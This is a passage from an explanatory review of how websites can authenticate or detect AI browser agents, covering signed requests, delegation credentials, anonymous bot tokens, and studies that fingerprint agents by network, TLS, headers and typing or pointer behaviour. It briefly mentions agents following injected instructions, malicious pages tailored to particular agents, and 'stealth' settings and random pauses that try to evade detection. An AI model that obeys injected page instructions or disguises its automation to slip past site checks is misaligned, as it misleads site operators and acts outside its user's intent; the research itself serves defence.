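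A credential signed by the customer is stronger evidence than one signed by the provider, but the customer needs a key and software to manage it. The railway could also issue the permission itself, after the customer signs in and approves a limited purchase on the railway's website. Many websites already give outside apps access to user accounts this way. The site doesn't have to trust the provider, but every site has to build an approval page, and the customer has to visit it before the agent can start.

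Meunier and Major leave delegation to a separate specification, and several groups have proposed candidates. In March 2026 Ankit Agarwal and Mike Jones presented KYAPay, a token system for agents' identity and payments, to a community group at W3C, a web standards body. Their demonstrations covered website navigation and card payment, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic Weekly 2026-03-31* (2026). A week later the same group heard a proposal called Model Context Protocol Identity, which covers delegation and accountability as well as identity, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026). Both were presentations to a discussion group, and neither proposal is close to being a standard that railways accept.

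Even a perfect credential would not prove that the customer wanted a particular purchase. An agent that has followed an injected instruction or misread the timetable can present the same credential when buying a ticket for the wrong train. The 60-euro limit usefully caps the loss, but it does not prove what the customer wanted either.

### Anonymous tokens

Some sites only need to know that a bot is acceptable and will not overload them. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for a bot to show this without revealing its identity.

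An organisation called an anchor first vets the bot's operator. It might check that the operator is a registered company, or charge a fee of 100 dollars. If satisfied, it issues a signed endorsement. When the bot first visits a site, it shows that it holds a valid endorsement by giving a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing else. The site, or a partner acting for it, then issues the bot a credential for a limited number of requests. The site can identify the anchor, but it cannot tell one endorsed bot from another or link two visits by the same bot.

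To stop a bot from collecting several credentials, the proof includes a code tied to the endorsement, the site's name and the current period. A second application to the same site in the same period produces the same code, so the site can refuse the application. Other sites receive different codes, so sites cannot link a bot's applications by comparing codes. Rescorla and Barnes note that the protocol they build on does not yet seem to put the site's identity into the code, and they warn that their design has not had significant security analysis.

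With this anonymity, site operators can still limit each bot's requests and turn away bots without an endorsement, but they cannot block one misbehaving bot by name, admit only a few chosen bots or audit what a particular bot did. Rescorla and Barnes accept this because it makes discrimination against individual bots harder. They also acknowledge that a bot operator could buy several endorsements if vetting is cheap, and that attacks such as mass testing of stolen passwords become harder to spot.

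This design might suit local agents better than the signing scheme does. Each copy of an extension could hold its own endorsement without giving sites a way to track its user, and a user who misused their endorsement would gain only a limited number of requests.

Related work at the IETF and W3C applies the same cryptography to people. For example, a device maker could issue a token confirming that a request comes from a genuine phone, without identifying the phone. Such tokens might reduce the number of CAPTCHAs, but they are a poor test for browser agents because a local agent runs on a person's genuine device, and the browser could present the same token whether the person or the agent was clicking.

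| Mechanism | What the site can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Signed request | Which address published the signer's key | The user, the permission and the purpose |
| Signature agent card | What the provider states about its agent | Whether the statements are true |
| Delegation credential | What the issuer states that the user allowed | Whether the user wanted this particular action |
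| Anonymous bot credential | That an accepted anchor vetted the bot, and that it is within its limit | Which bot it is and who runs it |
| Anonymous device or person token | That the issuer vouches for a device or a person | Whether a person or software is acting |

### Gatekeepers, small developers and privacy

Critics of Web Bot Auth worry mainly about what sites will do once signing is common. At the Montréal meeting, Daniel Gillmor predicted that sites and evasive bots would continue their contest, and that the scheme's overall effect would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Mark Nottingham, who had made the original case for the project, saw a risk that reputation, which bots build up over time, would favour those that are already large. Intermediaries are also a concern, because a few companies that check signatures for many sites could in effect decide which agents get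 in.

Supporters can answer that the protocol has no built-in gatekeeper. Any provider with a domain can publish a key, any site can check it, as SeatGeek did, and registries can be hosted on any server. The charter also tells the working group to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". This is a good answer about the technology, but a weaker one to Gillmor's point about whom sites will choose to trust. A site operator with little time will probably admit the few providers it knows or accept its delivery network's list. John Levine compared the problem to email, where reputation systems are still imperfect after three decades. Anonymous credentials would not remove gatekeepers either, since somebody has to run the anchors, and Rescorla and Barnes expect that a large delivery network might do so.

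The burden on small developers is partly technical, since they need a domain, a directory that stays online, signing code and a routine for replacing keys. Meunier and Major reply that the alternatives are worse, because a dedicated block of IP addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge to set up. Singh (2026) proposes in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* that third parties host the directory. That would reduce the work, but developers would depend on the host to publish the right keys. Signing is a modest task compared with running a browser agent. Getting thousands of sites to accept an unfamiliar name is likely to be much harder, and a hosted directory doesn't help with that. Alissa Cooper made a similar distinction in Montréal, saying that commercial companies would be fine and that the group should focus on well-meaning independents with few resources.

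The sharpest exchange was about privacy. Rescorla argued that the internet is for its users and that the group should not end anonymous browsing. Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, using a bot to check the prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, a shop can show it different prices or block it.

Meunier and Major answer that signing is voluntary, that a missing signature gives a site no grounds for treating a visitor differently, and that a key should stand for a company or a role, never for an individual. The last point protects OpenAI's customers, who all get the same kind of signature, but not a programmer who runs a personal agent under a personal domain, because every signed request leads back to that person. If enough sites refuse unsigned agents, signing will also no longer be voluntary in practice, and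 the Consumer Reports bot will have to sign, pass for a human or stay away. Rescorla and Barnes designed their anonymous credentials for this situation. The working group's July 2026 agenda (IETF, 2026) gave their proposal 40 minutes, the same as the signing scheme, and six weeks later the group adopted the signing scheme as its own draft.

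## What do the connection and the browser reveal?

A browser agent that doesn't sign its requests or name itself still leaves technical traces of where it connects from and what software and machine it uses. Two experiments from 2026 measured how well these traces identify such an agent. In both, researchers sent known visitors to test sites they had set up and recorded what the sites received.

Fayolle and colleagues made their visits between 28 January and 24 February, using six agents. ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern ran in the cloud, Claude for Chrome, OpenClaw and Crawl4AI ran on the researchers' laptops, and Browser Use ran in both places. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that can take over the user's own Chrome, and Crawl4AI is closer to a crawler with a language model attached. For comparison, the team also recorded visits by simple download scripts, by browsers under the control of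 ordinary scripts, and by the researchers themselves. Most of the agents had to fill in a short form and report a code that changed with every page load, so they could not rely on a stored copy of the page. Of 1,449 visits, 1,383 produced usable records. The team left out typing and mouse movements because it wanted to know what a site can learn without observing a visitor's behaviour.

Kang and colleagues tested AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, the computer-use models of Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI's agent, which they call Operator. Each agent made 30 runs through seven pages. Thirty volunteers visited the same pages, and three conventional crawlers made 30 sessions each. Their recording system, MARK, logs the timing of requests, the encrypted connection, the headers and the visitor's actions on the page.

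### The IP address

A site operator can look up an IP address in a commercial database to learn which network it belongs to, whether a hosting company runs that network, and whether anyone has reported the address for abuse. People mostly browse from home, office or mobile networks, so a visitor from a data centre is more likely to be software, though some people also appear to come from data centres, for instance when they use a VPN.

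Fayolle and colleagues found that cloud agents took two opposite approaches.

| Visitor | Networks it came from | Share of addresses that the database labelled as hosting |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and local agents | 1 | 0% |
| ChatGPT Agent | 1 | 88% |
| Skyvern | 34 | 1% |
| Browser Use, cloud | 35 | 2% |
| Browser Use, cloud, in "stealth" mode | 3 | 98% |

ChatGPT Agent always connected through Cloudflare's network in the European Union. The database missed about an eighth of the agent's addresses, so a rule that blocks hosting companies can miss even an agent that doesn't try to hide its network.

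Skyvern and the ordinary cloud version of Browser Use came through residential proxies in the United States, so their visits appear to come from many unrelated households. An American address might be slightly unusual for someone booking a train from Lyon to Paris on a French railway's site, but a tourist could make the same booking from home. Blocking the address could also shut out the people who live there.

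A local agent shares its user's address, which is therefore no evidence of which of them is clicking.

### The TLS fingerprint

JA4 condenses the browser's opening message into a short code. The code for ChatGPT Agent begins with "t13d2812h2". The "t" stands for TCP (QUIC, the newer way to carry web traffic, gets a "q"), and "13" stands for version 1.3 of the encryption protocol. The "d" means that the message includes the site's domain name. The "28" and "12" are the numbers of encryption methods and extensions (optional features) the message lists, and "h2" stands for the second version of HTTP. Two further groups of characters summarise these lists. JA4 sorts the extensions before summarising them, because Chrome shuffles their order and would otherwise produce a new code each time.

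Chrome and related browsers use a different networking library from Firefox, so an agent that operates a standard copy of Chrome sends Chrome's opening message. Fayolle and colleagues recorded only 21 different codes across the experiment, and changing an agent's language model had no significant effect on the codes.

ChatGPT Agent stood out anyway. All 65 of its connections had the same code, which no other visitor had. Its user-agent string named Chrome, but it offered 28 encryption methods over TCP, while the researchers' own Chrome offered 15. The message also included an option that otherwise appeared only in connections from download scripts. Fayolle and colleagues suggest that OpenAI wanted to support websites with old encryption settings. Another possibility is that a relay in OpenAI's cloud, rather than the browser, opens the connection to the site. Either way, a site can detect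 the mismatch between the connection and the user-agent string before it delivers a page.

This result also casts doubt on Kang and colleagues' finding that 39% of Operator's HTTP/2 sessions came from Firefox. They attributed those sessions to Firefox because the codes began with "t13d2812h2". But ChatGPT Agent's code begins the same way, and Fayolle and colleagues' Firefox connections over TCP offered 17 encryption methods, not the 28 indicated by that code. Kang and colleagues probably recorded OpenAI's own networking software.

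A code can also change for reasons unrelated to identity. When a browser returns to a site it visited recently, it can resume the earlier encrypted session, which adds an extension to the message and changes the code. Kang and colleagues describe Skyvern as uniquely identifiable by its 17 extensions, where the other agents mostly had 16. But the final part of Skyvern's code matches one that Fayolle and colleagues also recorded from Skyvern, and Fayolle and colleagues trace the extra extension to resumed sessions. An ordinary Chrome user returning to the site would probably send the same message, so an operator who treated it as a sign of Skyvern would risk flagging returning customers.

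The connection can also reveal a browser's age. In November 2024 Chrome switched to a newer method of agreeing on encryption keys, meant to withstand quantum computers. Kang and colleagues found the older method in 36% of HTTP/2 connections from both AutoGen and Browser Use. A person's Chrome normally updates itself, but an agent may come with its own copy of the browser, which stays at one version until someone replaces it. An old browser is weak evidence of an agent on its own, since some people postpone updates.

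### Request headers

Browsers describe themselves more than once in each request. Chrome sends a user-agent string and "client hints", a second set of headers with its brand and version. A third group, called fetch metadata, shows whether the request is for a page, an image or something else, and whether it came from the same site. In a person's browser, these descriptions normally agree.

Kang and colleagues found several agents with inconsistent headers. Nearly all of AutoGen's requests had client hints for "HeadlessChrome", the name Chrome uses when it runs without a visible window, but their user-agent string was usually that of Microsoft Edge. Every request from Browser Use broke at least one of the researchers' rules for fetch metadata. One rule flags image requests that appear to come from no page, because browsers load embedded images from within a page.

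The headers of the Anthropic and Google models were even easier to recognise. They named HeadlessChrome and left out the preferred language in every request. They were so similar that Kang and colleagues suggest the two models share a back-end system. A simpler explanation is that both were probably used with the same kind of windowless Chrome, since these models only return mouse and keyboard actions and whoever runs them supplies the browser. In Fayolle and colleagues' experiment, Anthropic's agent ran as an extension and sent the headers of the laptop's normal Chrome, so a site operator who had learned to recognise "Claude" from the first experiment would have missed it.

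Browsers send their headers in a fixed order, but Kang and colleagues found a new order in almost every page request from every agent. They conclude that agents rearrange headers to suit the task. This is hard to believe, because the browser assembles the headers and the language model never touches them. The recording software may have changed the order, since it was written in Go, a programming language whose standard web library does not preserve it.

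Skyvern's headers were the most like those of a person's browser, apart from their order and one unusual privacy header. OpenAI's agent also looked much like an ordinary browser, except for the added signature headers that identify its provider.

### Attributes that scripts can read

The scripts on Fayolle and colleagues' pages collected the browser's version, languages, fonts and plugins, the screen and window sizes, the number of processor cores, the amount of memory, the battery's state, and the permissions the browser had granted.

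A cloud agent may run on an unusual virtual machine. ChatGPT Agent always had a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. Skyvern usually had 32 cores, and it was the only visitor to use Microsoft Edge, in its Linux version. Browser Use's cloud machines had between 2 and 64 cores.

Permissions also helped distinguish the agents' browsers from ordinary ones. A script can check whether the site may use the microphone, the user's location or notifications, and an ordinary browser usually reports that the user must be asked first. Browser Use's browsers had denied most permissions in advance. In ChatGPT Agent's browser, most of these queries failed altogether.

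Browsers controlled by ordinary automation scripts are easier to detect. They normally set an attribute called navigator.webdriver, which is meant to show a page that software is in control. Fayolle and colleagues considered this attribute enough to identify the three automation tools they tested: Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer.

*A Whole New World* (2025), which describes how malicious sites could show agents different pages from those people see, argues that agents look much more alike than human visitors do. Many of one provider's agents run on copies of the same machine, while people own different computers and customise them. This uniformity makes a cloud agent easy to recognise once a site operator has seen it, and it also helps attackers prepare a page for one particular agent.

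Local agents lack this uniformity. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw ran on laptops with 8 cores and an up-to-date Chrome, and the site recorded those attributes. They don't suggest an agent, and neither do the permissions in Claude's browser, which were close to those in the human visits.

A local agent that runs as an extension may leave a different trace. *A Whole New World* notes that a page can sometimes detect an extension by probing for its identifier or for files the extension loads into pages. But finding the extension shows only that the user has installed it. People with the ChatGPT extension presumably still do much of their browsing themselves, so its presence doesn't reveal whether the person or the agent is buying the train ticket.

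### "Stealth" settings

Some agents offer settings meant to hide automation. Fayolle and colleagues repeated their visits with these settings switched on in Crawl4AI and Browser Use, and found that the settings often made the agents stand out more.

The attributes of a real browser are consistent with each other because they all come from one program on one machine. Software that overwrites a few of them can create a combination that no real browser has, and a site operator can spot the contradiction without knowing the true values. Crawl4AI's stealth mode produced such contradictions. Browser Use's stealth mode had a different problem, which was that it connected from data centres, although the normal cloud mode used household connections. The researchers could not tell whether this was a mistake. The TLS fingerprints were much the same in both modes.

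Two products are a small sample, and developers can fix published flaws. But they have to keep every layer consistent with the others, because a site needs to find only one mismatch.

### How telling is a single value?

To compare signals, Fayolle and colleagues gave each value a V-score, which is high when a tool nearly always shows the value and other tools rarely do:

V-score = P(value | tool) × (1 − P(value | other tools))

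The first factor is the share of the tool's visits that show the value, and the second is the share of all other visits that do not show it. "Tools" here include human visitors.

ChatGPT Agent's screen gets the highest possible score. All its visits had a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, so the first factor is 1. No other visitor had that screen, so the second factor is 1 − 0 = 1, and the product is 1.

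The most common TLS fingerprint of Claude for Chrome is the one Chrome sends when it resumes a session over QUIC, so it does little to separate Claude from ordinary Chrome users. It appeared in 60% of Claude's connections and in about 12% of all others, which gives a middling score of 0.60 × 0.88 = 0.53. However, it also appeared in 9 of the 20 connections that the researchers made themselves in Chrome.

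The score doesn't show this because humans made only 40 of the 1,383 visits and hardly affected the average for "other tools". If the only other visitors had been those people using Chrome, the score would have been 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33. The fingerprint appeared in 60% of Claude's visits and 45% of the human visits, so for a site trying to tell Claude from a person in Chrome, seeing it raises the odds that the visitor is Claude by only a third.

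Fayolle and colleagues also add up the V-scores of all the values that an attribute takes for a tool, and call the total an A-score. This helps when a tool's values vary. The number of cores varied so much across Browser Use's cloud machines that the most common number, 10, has a V-score of only 0.18. But most of the other numbers were rare elsewhere too, so the A-score is 0.81.

The A-score is the probability that a random visit by the tool and a random visit by anyone else show different values for an attribute. A high score does not mean that a site can recognise the tool, because two random visits will often differ on an attribute with many possible values, just as two random people usually have different birthdays. Claude for Chrome has an A-score of 0.86 for its TLS fingerprints, even though all three also appeared in human visits.

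Another difficulty is that the cookie signal depends on knowing which visits are human. Claude for Chrome's cookie handling has a V-score of 0.97, based on the value "shares a cookie with a human visit". The researchers already had this information, but a railway would have to work out which visits were human first, and if it could do that, it could identify agents without the cookie.

### Naming the visitor

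Fayolle and colleagues then tested whether a random forest could identify the visitor from its traces. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which classifies a visit through a series of simple questions and then votes on the label. They trained the forest on four-fifths of the visits and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times with different random splits. They left out the simple download scripts, which don't run page scripts and so have no browser attributes.

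| Evidence | Share of visits labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| TLS fingerprint | 45.4% |
| IP address and network | 59.6% |
| IP address, network and TLS fingerprint | 80.6% |
| Browser attributes | 93.1% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

The task was to pick the right tool from a long list, so a score of 45.4% is better than the same score would be in a choice between human and agent. The TLS fingerprint identified ChatGPT Agent every time but could not tell apart local agents that all used Chrome.

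Combining layers works better because each fails to separate different agents. The browser attributes failed to separate only the normal and stealth versions of Browser Use's cloud agent, which ran on similar machines. The IP address separates these two easily, because one connected from households and the other from data centres. With the IP address and TLS fingerprint, the forest could identify every cloud agent correctly even before the page had loaded, although the local agents still overlapped at that point.

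Wang and colleagues found browser fingerprints less useful. Several of the seven agents they tested had the same fingerprint, so it could not tell them apart, and the visitor's behaviour on the page was a much better guide. The two studies used different agents and collected different attributes, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Kang and colleagues also trained a set of decision trees on 29 features of the connection, 35 of the headers, 9 of the timing of requests and 108 of the visitor's behaviour. They trained the trees on 29 runs of each visitor and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this until every run had been tested. The trees were 74.7% accurate using the connection alone and 82.0% using the headers alone. Using all the features, they were 97.1% accurate for agents and humans.

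Timing alone scored 100%, which is suspiciously high. Kang and colleagues warn that an agent's pace may change with the task, the network or the model. They also calculated one timing measure, the variability of the request rate, after pooling all of an agent's runs. This may be a more basic problem, because every run of that agent then has the same value. If the trees received that value, it effectively labelled each run with its agent, and no site could calculate it for a new visitor.

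Their test of early recognition is closer to what a site operator needs. It used the F1 score to measure how well the trees identified visitors from only their first few requests. For Skyvern, for example, the score combines the share of visits labelled "Skyvern" that were Skyvern's with the share of Skyvern's visits that received that label. Averaged over all types of visitor, the F1 score passed 60% after three requests. Headers and connection data contributed most at that stage, and timing was almost useless.

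A single page with images and scripts usually triggers more than three requests, so the railway could make a first guess before the visitor clicked anything. At 60%, the guess would be wrong too often to justify refusing a sale, but it might be good enough to decide which visitors to watch more closely.

### Why the same methods may do worse elsewhere

Both classifiers could choose only among the visitors they were trained on, so they would label a new agent as whichever known visitor it most resembled, which might be a human. Known agents also change. Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools within four months, and OpenAI has since introduced ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, which may not have ChatGPT Agent's unusual screen.

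The evidence on human visits is even more limited. Fayolle and colleagues made all 40 visits themselves, on two Linux laptops with the same processor. Half of those visits were in Firefox, which none of their agents used, so the browser alone set them apart. That leaves 20 human visits in Chrome to compare with the local agents, or about four in each round of testing. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not apply to other browsers, operating systems or hardware.

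With so few machines, a classifier can also pick up differences that are unrelated to the agent. The most common screen in the human visits was 2560 by 1440 pixels, while for Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw it was 1920 by 1080. All of them ran on the same two laptops, so the difference may only reflect which monitor was plugged in. Battery state and storage use, which the team also recorded, vary from day to day. Some of the 99.3% may depend on such incidental differences, which would not help a site recognise Claude on someone else's computer.

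Kang and colleagues had 30 human participants, which gives their behavioural data more variety. But to protect the participants' privacy, all of them used one of the researchers' laptops and its Wi-Fi connection, so their connection and header data look like those of a single visitor.

These weaknesses matter most for local agents. ChatGPT Agent's TLS fingerprint and virtual machine came from OpenAI's own systems, so any site it visited at the time could have recorded much the same signals. A local agent uses its user's own network, browser and computer, so a site has to rely mainly on how the visitor types, scrolls and clicks to tell the agent from the user.

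## Do typing, scrolling and clicking give an agent away?

Wang and colleagues used typing, scrolling and clicking behaviour to tell seven browser agents from people, and from one another, almost without error. Five of the seven were local agents, which a site can hardly recognise from the connection or the browser. But this was a controlled experiment, and some of its conditions made the task easier than it would be on a real site.

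### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues built a test site with a flight-booking form, a shop and a discussion forum. Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern each made about 1,000 visits, split equally among the three tasks. The local agents ran on a MacBook, a Windows laptop and an Ubuntu desktop, where supported. Each visit had its own random web address, so the researchers knew which agent had made it.

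For comparison, 56 students did each task three times on their own computers. The team counted 546 human sessions, slightly more than the 504 this plan would produce.

A script on the pages recorded browser attributes and page events. For each visit, the researchers turned the attributes into 418 features and the events into 50, such as the median time between key presses. They then trained an XGBoost classifier on four-fifths of the visits and tested it on the rest. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

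| Evidence | F1 score, agents only | F1 score, agents and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Browser attributes | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Behaviour | 0.9993 | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An F1 score of 1 means that every label was right. But for almost every test visit, the training data contained hundreds of visits by the same agent, to the same form, with the same instructions. It probably also contained other sessions by the same students. The scores show that the agents behaved consistently and differently from this group of people, but they don't measure how well a classifier would label unfamiliar visitors.

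### Typing

The students typed more slowly and less regularly than any agent, and they often pressed the next key before releasing the last one. Wang and colleagues measured the average time between keys and the average time each key stayed down, in milliseconds.

| Visitor | How text got into a field | Between keys | Key held down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Mostly key presses | 120 | 97 |
| Skyvern | Key presses, with a script for the first part of long texts | 9.5 | 11.3 |
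| Browser Use | Key presses | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Manus | Key presses | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Claude for Chrome | A script, or key presses when told to type | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasting with Ctrl+V | – | 66.6 |
| Comet | A paste event from software, after Ctrl+A on Windows | – | 3.0 |
| Atlas | A paste event from software | – | – |

These differences arise because an agent's language model usually produces the whole text for a field at once, for example "Lyon Part-Dieu", and sends it to the automation software in a single command. The software can then enter the text by simulating key presses, pasting it, or changing the field's value directly with a script.

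Different ways of filling in a field produce different events on the page. Simulated typing produces an event whenever a key goes down or comes up. A script may produce only a change event, which fires when a field's content changes. Claude for Chrome normally filled in fields this way. Browser Use cleared each field before typing in it, which added a change event, so it produced about twice as many change events as the other agents on the flight form.

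The software's settings don't fully determine the typing rhythm a site measures. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds between keys and a hold of 1 millisecond, but the test site recorded a gap of about 5 milliseconds and a hold of about 10. Wang and colleagues suggest that events queue up while the browser redraws the page and then arrive in bursts. The same agent might therefore have a different rhythm on a slower computer or a more complicated page.

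Some signals are suspicious only because they contradict each other. For example, ChatGPT Agent pressed Ctrl+V to paste even on visits when its browser reported a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

Other signals are weak evidence of an agent. Manus and Skyvern used the delete keys about as often as the students did. The students were presumably correcting mistakes, while Manus pressed delete before filling in a field. Skyvern repeatedly typed a text, deleted all of it and typed an equivalent one, perhaps because its model was trying out several versions. Pasting is also weak evidence by itself, since people paste too, and password managers fill in forms by script.

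The user's instructions can also change an agent's behaviour. For the forum task, the researchers told every agent to type its reply instead of pasting it. Claude for Chrome switched from its script to key presses, but Atlas, ChatGPT Agent and Comet kept pasting.

### Scrolling and the pointer

All seven agents scrolled in jumps, whereas people usually scroll smoothly. Skyvern and Manus tended to jump straight to the element they needed and landed at the same positions on repeated visits. This suggests that they located the element in the page's structure before scrolling. Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Comet and ChatGPT Agent moved down the page in several shorter steps, which is how an agent that works from screenshots has to search a page. Browser Use made both direct jumps and shorter steps.

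For the proprietary agents, this link between scrolling and reading is inferred from their behaviour. The evidence is better for Skyvern, because it uses Playwright, an automation library that by default scrolls an element into view instantly.

The students mostly scrolled for longer and farther than the agents, but ChatGPT Agent exceeded the students on both measures. A site operator who treated long scrolls as a sign of a human visitor would have failed to detect it.

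Pointer movement separated people from agents more clearly. When a person moves a mouse, the browser reports a stream of positions along a slightly curved path. An agent's command contains only a target, so the automation software places the pointer there and clicks. The page receives one movement event, then the press and the release. None of the seven agents produced a continuous path between clicks. In the combined classifier, the range of curvature in the pointer's path was the second most useful behavioural feature, after whether the visitor had pasted anything.

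A missing pointer path does not prove that a visitor is an agent, because people who tap a touchscreen or move through a form with the Tab key do not leave one either.

Kang and colleagues reported behaviour that seems to conflict with these findings. On a page with a short form, the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI moved the pointer more than 150 pixels and pressed about 40 to 70 keys. Skyvern and AutoGen moved it less and pressed almost no keys. The pointer results may not actually conflict, because the study measured the total length of the pointer's path, and a single jump of 150 pixels has the same length as a smooth movement over that distance.

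The two studies' typing results are harder to reconcile. Skyvern pressed keys in one study but hardly any in the other, and OpenAI's agent pasted text in one and typed it in the other. The teams may have tested different versions or set the agents up differently. Either way, a detection rule based on one study's typing measurements could fail for the same product a few months later.

Kang and colleagues also noticed that the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Skyvern, skipped the last of the seven pages in all 30 runs, but AutoGen and Browser Use did not. The researchers think that the first four listed the pages before starting and dropped the final one, while the other two decided step by step.

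### Unfamiliar tasks and short visits

Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two of their three tasks and tested it on the third to see whether it worked beyond the tasks it was trained on.

| Task missing from training | F1 score from behaviour | F1 score from behaviour and browser attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shop | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

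Behaviour became a much less reliable clue because different tasks call for different actions. Flight booking involves many short fields, date pickers and menus, while the forum requires one long text. Skyvern, for example, presses keys for at most the last 20 characters of a text, so it seems to type a city's name but fill in most of a long forum post by script.

Adding browser attributes almost eliminated the loss, because they do not change with the task. But the agents ran on the same machines in training and testing, and each student used their own computer for all three tasks. A railway's website would encounter Claude for Chrome on thousands of laptops absent from the training data. For local agents on a new site, the scores from behaviour alone may therefore be the better guide.

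Those scores cover humans and seven agents together, so the railway couldn't tell from a low score whether the classifier had confused Comet with Atlas or customers with agents. The differences between the students and the agents were large, and Wang and colleagues think that some of them may carry over to other agents, but they didn't test any agent that was missing from the training data.

A site that wants to intervene during a visit also needs to detect agents quickly. The researchers repeated their test with only the first 5 seconds of behaviour, then 10, and so on up to 180. The score levelled off after about one minute when browser attributes were included, and after about three minutes with behaviour alone. Most agents finished their tasks within three minutes, so a site relying on behaviour alone might not reach its best score until after an agent had bought the ticket.

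### Why two studies disagree about browser attributes

Browser attributes gave an F1 score of only 0.82 in this experiment, but 93.1% accuracy in the one by Fayolle and colleagues. The F1 score combines scores for each type of visitor, while accuracy is the share of individual visits labelled correctly. The experiments differed more in what the teams tested than in how they scored the results.

| | Wang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
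|---|---|---|
| Agents | Seven, of which five ran locally | Six, some in several modes |
| Other automated visitors | None | Browsers controlled by ordinary scripts |
| Machines for local agents | A Mac, a Windows laptop and an Ubuntu desktop | Two Ubuntu laptops |
| Human visits | 546, on the students' own computers | 40, on the same two laptops |
| Evidence | Mainly properties of the machine, such as screen, fonts and processor cores | Also the browser's version, permissions and request headers |

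All the errors in Wang and colleagues' browser test came from confusing Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome with each other. On the MacBook, these three agents had the same browser fingerprint because they ran on the same computer and did not change its attributes. Atlas ran only on the Mac, so the fingerprint appeared most often in Atlas's visits, and the classifier labelled it "Atlas" every time. It therefore mislabelled every Mac visit by Claude for Chrome, half of that agent's total.

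The classifier labelled the students and the other four agents perfectly, so the score of 0.82 doesn't mean that browser attributes often confused agents with people. But the perfect result for students doesn't show that these attributes can distinguish people from agents, because the students used their own computers, whose fingerprints did not match those of the researchers' machines. If a student had installed Claude for Chrome on their own computer, student and agent could have had the same fingerprint. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such overlaps may occur in practice.

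Fayolle and colleagues' evidence included details that can differ between two browsers on one machine, such as permissions and browser versions. These details can distinguish agents that share a screen, fonts and a processor. The script-controlled browsers, which are easy to spot, and incidental differences in how the laptops were set up may also have raised the researchers' score.

The two experiments largely agree where they overlap. Both recorded the same unusual screen size and number of processor cores for ChatGPT Agent. Wang and colleagues could also recognise Skyvern when it ran on their own computers, because it replaced some of the browser's attributes. On a Mac, it reported a New York time zone, while the other agents reported Los Angeles. A local agent that leaves the user's browser unchanged provides neither kind of clue.

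### Which language model is acting?

The same agent software can run with different language models. Fayolle and colleagues, for example, tested Browser Use with one of Anthropic's models and with Browser Use's own model. Identifying the software therefore may not reveal which model is choosing the actions.

Two experiments separate the effect of the software from that of the model. Kang and colleagues ran AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern with the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and could still tell the three apart, so the software alone can make agents distinguishable. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) instead ran 14 models with the same harness, Midscene.js. A harness is the software that shows the page to the model and carries out the model's commands. Midscene.js shows the model only screenshots.

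Each model attempted 600 questions on Wikipedia and 450 shopping tasks on Amazon, without checking out. A script injected into the pages recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and page changes. The researchers calculated 41 features from these events, including the pauses between them, click positions and scroll depth. They did not use network data or browser attributes.

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that their classifier identified the model with an F1 score of "up to 96%". It reached that score for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of four sets of tasks. Averaged over all 14 models, it scored between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the tasks, far better than the roughly 0.07 expected from guessing. Scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.68 to 0.92 for GPT-5.4.

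Timing was the most informative evidence. After each action, the model must examine a new screenshot and choose what to do next, and some models take longer or vary more in how long they take. Kang and colleagues saw similar timing differences in complete products. OpenAI's agent acted in quick bursts between long pauses, while AutoGen, which calls its model for every action, had the longest gaps between events.

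These pauses could reflect the servers as much as the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues checked this by running three open models under two serving programs. A classifier trained on visits with one program scored about 0.83 to 0.84 on visits with the other. They did not vary the type of processor or the servers' location, and a commercial model's speed may also change with demand.

Speed was only part of the signal. Adding random pauses between actions made the original classifier much worse, but it largely recovered once the researchers trained it on visits with such pauses. It then relied more on what the models did, such as where they clicked. In another test, the researchers instructed four models to follow a fixed browsing procedure. The score fell from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after retraining.

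### Limits of identifying the model

A classifier trained to recognise models in one harness can fail in another. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier on six models running in Midscene.js and tested it on the same models in Browser Use, then did the reverse. Scores across the tasks ranged from 0.10 to 0.21 in both directions, compared with 0.17 for guessing. When the training data included both harnesses, scores rose to between 0.74 and 0.81. A site would therefore need examples of each combination of model and harness it wanted to recognise, and could need new examples when either was updated.

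The classifier also transferred poorly between sites. It scored 0.30 when trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, and 0.26 when trained on Amazon and tested on Wikipedia. It needed a fairly long visit, too. The average score was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. An agent that fills in a short railway form by script might never produce 100 events.

The classifier also has trouble recognizing when a model is new to it. The researchers left each model out of training in turn and tested whether the classifier could flag it as unknown. They measured this by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.60, and the best result was 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when the classifier had been trained on it, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks.

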